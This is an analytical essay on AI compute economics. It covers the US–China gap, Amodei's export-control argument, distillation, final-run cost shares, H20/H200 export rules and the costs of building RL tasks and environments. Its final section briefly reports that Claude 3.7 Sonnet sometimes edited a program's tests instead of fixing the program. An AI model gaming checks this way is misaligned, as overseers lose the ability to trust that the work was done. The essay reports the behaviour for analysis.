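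Chinese developers seem to trail American ones by much less than 1.7 years. Researchers in both countries put the American lead at roughly six months, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* (November 2026). At a fourfold improvement a year, six months of progress is equivalent to only doubling compute. Either the leading Chinese developers have more than a tenth of their American rivals' relevant compute, or they make up the difference through growing budgets, copied methods and distillation.

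Pilz and colleagues then drop the assumption of fixed budgets. Large developers have raised their spending much faster than others, which increases the ratio between their budgets. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If a follower that started with a tenth of OpenAI's compute had doubled its budget in that time, the ratio would have risen from 10 to 15.

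A narrow gap in scores can still be worth a lot of money. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a small advantage over competitors can bring most of the profit. They add that an early leader may keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, because it has built its model into products that people already use.

### Amodei's argument

The best-known argument that savings don't help followers catch up is Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek released R1. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that when a method becomes more efficient, companies spend the same amount or more to train a better model, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. Spending on reinforcement learning has grown since then, which is consistent with his argument but may have other causes.

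He illustrates this with a coding test on which a $1 million model solves 20% of the tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds 20 percentage points. A method that halves the cost of training adds about 6 points to every developer's score and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

But Amodei also expected fewer companies to have good reasoning models over time, which doesn't follow from the straight line alone. He described early 2025 as a temporary "crossover point". Reinforcement learning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and many companies could afford that. He expected them to drop out as the price of a competitive run rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. In this argument, the leaders pull ahead because they have larger budgets, and cheaper training only delays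 when their followers run out of money. If a competitive run costs $500 million, a fourfold saving brings it down to $125 million, still too much for a company with $50 million.

This forecast hasn't clearly come true. Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and the six-month gap estimated for late 2026 is no larger. These comparisons are rough, and Tang Jie, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to argue for tighter export controls.

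### Who has a method, and for how long

The effect of a fourfold saving on the ratio between leader and follower depends on whether both have it. A tenfold ratio rises to 40 if only the leader has the saving and falls to 2.5 if only the follower does.

Published methods probably help followers most. The leaders publish little. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek and MiniMax, by contrast, have published much of what they know about training. If a leader already uses its own private version of a published method, only the followers learn anything new from the paper. Patel and Kourabi reported in 2025 that the PPO large labs use internally differs materially from the public version that researchers usually compare with GRPO. Some of GRPO's advantage may therefore exist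 only for developers outside those labs.

But the leading developers read the papers too. MiniMax published CISPO in June 2025, and the ScaleRL study adopted it the same year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) doubts that copying favours smaller developers by much, because methods and researchers move in both directions. It also doubts that smaller developers invent faster. They have an incentive to try risky ideas that save compute, but they also need compute to test whether an idea works at scale. Leaders can pay more for researchers, and one of them, OpenAI, introduced reasoning models.

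Private methods don't stay private for long. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI estimates that a developer that understood a new method at once would still need perhaps three months for its own training run.

A leader doesn't need to keep any single method secret for years, though, if it keeps finding new ones. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly discovers methods that yield savings of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. A company that always has two secret methods that each yield a twofold saving keeps a fourfold advantage, even if each method leaks within six months.

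A method that everyone knows can also help some developers more than others. A developer that can afford very long rollouts gains more from DeepSeek-V4's attention design than one training on short mathematics problems. Sending only the changed weights is more useful to developers with fewer resources, since a developer with one large cluster hardly needs it.

### A cheap final run is a small part of the bill

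Reports of a cheap training run usually give the cost of the final run, the one that produced the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on R&D compute. For OpenAI, they use an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) disclosed this spending when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the two companies' final runs from published details of the models.

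| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Going by these shares, a developer should expect to spend 4 to 10 times the price of its final runs on R&D compute. Comparing only final runs also understates the gap in spending between the companies. OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on all R&D compute.

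If followers could copy what works, they would need fewer experiments, and final runs would make up a larger share of their spending. Z.ai's share doesn't fit that pattern. MiniMax's does, but it depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video model, Hailuo. Excluding Hailuo's training runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. It would be hard to draw a conclusion from only three companies, and Denain and Wu don't draw one.

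Still, given these proportions, a follower would save the most by skipping some of the work that precedes the final run. If a company spends $10 million on the final run and $90 million on the work leading up to it, making the final run four times cheaper saves $7.5 million. Learning enough from other companies to skip half of the earlier work saves $45 million. Cheaper generation can approach that saving only to the extent that it also makes the experiments cheaper.

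### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher. In the simplest version, the developer collects the teacher's answers, including the reasoning if it is visible, and fine-tunes the student on them. The student learns much of what the teacher learned by reinforcement learning, without having to repeat the teacher's failed attempts.

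Distilling a reasoning model can take little compute. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that text once takes about 540 H100-hours, by the 6N rule and at 40% utilisation. R1's own reinforcement learning and the creation of its fine-tuning data took 147,000 H800-hours. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics exam, and R1 scored 79.8%. Smaller students scored 55.5% at 7 billion parameters and 28.9% at 1.5 billion.

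Benchmarks may overstate how good distilled models are, so Epoch AI also looked at broader evidence. It tentatively guesses that distillation makes a follower several times more efficient, but not ten times. If distillation saved the follower a factor of three and the leader nothing, the leader's tenfold advantage would fall to 3.3-fold. If each tenfold increase added 10 points, the gap would shrink from 10 points to about 5. Distillation favours the follower more clearly than any of the other savings discussed so far.

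Distillation requires a teacher model that can already do the task, so it can help followers catch up with the leader but not overtake it. A leader can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to chosen customers. Epoch AI, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, expects followers to still need large-scale reinforcement learning to build models that reason well across many kinds of environment.

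DeepSeek-V4's developers used a form of distillation that is closer to reinforcement learning. They trained specialist models first, then combined their abilities in one model by on-policy distillation. Here the student writes the rollouts itself, and the teacher only assigns a probability to each token the student chose. A common version penalises each token by

log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

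If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the penalty is log 10, or 2.3. If they agree, it is zero. The student gets feedback on every token, instead of GRPO's single reward per rollout. It also learns from its own mistakes, which would not appear in text that the teacher wrote.

On-policy distillation therefore uses rollouts as reinforcement learning does, so cheaper generation also makes it cheaper. If the teacher is the same size as the student, its pass adds 2N FLOPs per token, so generation would still take about two thirds of the GPU time at the utilisation figures used earlier. But the method needs the teacher's probabilities, and a developer that buys answers from a competitor usually gets little more than the text. It suits a company that has its own specialist models or uses an open-weight teacher.

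Some developers may be getting that text from competitors on a large scale. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, the most of the three. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, they would have cost $1 million, almost twice the rental bill for M1's reinforcement learning run. So distillation on this scale isn't always cheaper than a final run, and much of its value may come from reducing the number of experiments a developer has to run.

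The evidence against Z.ai is much weaker. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, found that GLM-5 often says it is Claude. Denain and Wu caution that the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

### Export rules and chips that are good at generation

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and for years it based the limits mainly on arithmetic speed. It measures this by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Generation depends more on memory bandwidth, which the 2023 rules didn't limit.

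Nvidia designed the H20 to fit those rules and gave it the best memory available, as Lennart Heim, one of Pilz's co-authors, explained on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. SemiAnalysis calculated before the launch that one of Nvidia's chips for China would be over 20% faster than an H100 at running language models. In his essay, Amodei argued for banning the H20.

*The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that the old rules date from when inference was a small part of building a frontier model, and that reinforcement learning and synthetic data have changed this. The table shows the size of the change for the earlier example of a model with 32 billion active parameters. It gives the chip time per million tokens, assuming that decode speed depends only on memory bandwidth and training speed only on arithmetic.

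| Chips | Generating | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s for both | 22 minutes | 8 minutes | 30 minutes |
| H20s for both | 18 minutes | 54 minutes | 72 minutes |
| H20s generate, H100s train | 18 minutes | 8 minutes | 26 minutes |

The H20's slow arithmetic is a severe handicap in pre-training, which involves no generation. But in reinforcement learning, H20s can do more than two thirds of the work, measured in chip time, at least as well as chips with faster arithmetic. A limit on arithmetic speed slows a developer less when the method needs more rollouts for each update.

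The current rules take memory into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. The seller must show, among other things, that its shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of its shipments to US customers.

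Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, with the H100's arithmetic and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts its processing power at more than six times the H20's. Its bandwidth is only 1.2 times as high. For a developer that already has H20s, H200s would therefore speed up the trainer and pre-training far more than decoding, although their larger memory also has room for more rollouts. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Nvidia had received export licences and Chinese orders for the H200 and had restarted production (*Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*, The Indian Express).

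The same report said that Nvidia was preparing inference chips based on technology from the company Groq for sale in China. In August, Nvidia denied a later report of such plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*. Groq's established design is fast because it keeps a model's weights in memory on the chip. The January rule's limit counts bandwidth to DRAM (separate memory chips), so it might not account for that on-chip memory.

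In November 2026 the government extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule, summarised in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

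Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is plenty for a reinforcement learning run of early 2025. A company with 750 H100s could repeat all of R1's reinforcement learning in about eight days, and M1's in two weeks. The threshold will matter for much larger runs. It also measures only arithmetic, not memory bandwidth. If the rule covers chips like the H20 at all, it would take about 5,000 of them to reach 12 million TPP, and they would have eight times the memory bandwidth of 750 H100s.

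Rollouts are also the easiest part of training to spread across different locations, so a developer might try to rent 700 chips in each of several places. The rule covers this by counting together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Enforcing this could be hard because separate sites generating rollouts exchange so little data.

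The Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign chips supply 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22%, Mint reports. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lost 24% of it, the leader would have 13 times as much compute as the follower instead of 10. If efficiency improved fourfold per year, the follower would need about two and a half months to make up the loss. If it also lost the smuggled chips, the leader would have 18.5 times as much compute, and the follower would need more than five months. The effect could be smaller if the government grants many licences, or larger if American companies take over the rented chips.

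Chinese chips may eventually fill part of the gap, most likely in generation. Their memory bandwidth grew by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, compared with 13% for other chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But Nvidia's B200 still had almost twice the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and export controls on high-bandwidth memory make it harder for Chinese manufacturers to catch up.

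### Tasks and environments cost the same for everyone

A developer needs tasks before any of these chips can generate a useful rollout, and for agents it also needs environments in which the model can act and software can check the result. Building them costs about the same whether the developer runs a thousand rollouts or a billion. If a set of tasks costs $10 million, a fourfold reduction in compute costs saves a large developer far more than a small one, both in dollars and as a share of the total bill.

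| Compute bill | Total with tasks | Total after the saving | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $110 million | $35 million | 68% |
| $10 million | $20 million | $12.5 million | 38% |
| $1 million | $11 million | $10.25 million | 7% |

A small developer would build or buy fewer tasks, or use public ones, but cutting back too far would limit what the model learns. Patel and Kourabi describe how much work went into the fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs that Alibaba used in one stage of training Qwen3. Every question had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its reach, and together the questions had to cover a broad range of subjects. Labs also hire people with doctorates to write difficult problems and the rubrics that another model uses to grade the answers.

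Environments for agents add engineering work. They have to respond quickly, survive crashes and keep the model from escaping or overloading the machine, often for hours at a time. They also need rewards that the model can't earn without doing the task properly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests for a program instead of fixing the program. If training rewards such edits, cheaper rollouts only lower the cost of reinforcing them. Patel and Kourabi conclude that reinforcement learning needs much larger engineering teams than pre-training does.

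Automation can lower these costs. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes how MiniMax turns public code changes from GitHub into programming tasks. An agent builds a working environment for each change and retries when the build fails, which happens more often outside Python. For a bug fix, the system then picks tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, plus tests that should pass both times, to check whether the model has broken something else. Another model checks that the written description matches the tests. MiniMax also inserts extra bugs to get several tasks out of one change. The code changes are free and much of the remaining work is inference, so cheaper inference lowers this part of the fixed cost too.

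A company whose customers already use AI for their work has another source of tasks. Patel and Kourabi consider data on user behaviour the most important data, and expect start-ups that have it to train specialised models without a large compute budget. Cursor, whose editor lets programmers accept or reject the model's work, roughly fits this description. Cheaper rollouts may be worth more to such a company than to a general follower, because it already has the tasks and doesn't need to match the leader at everything.
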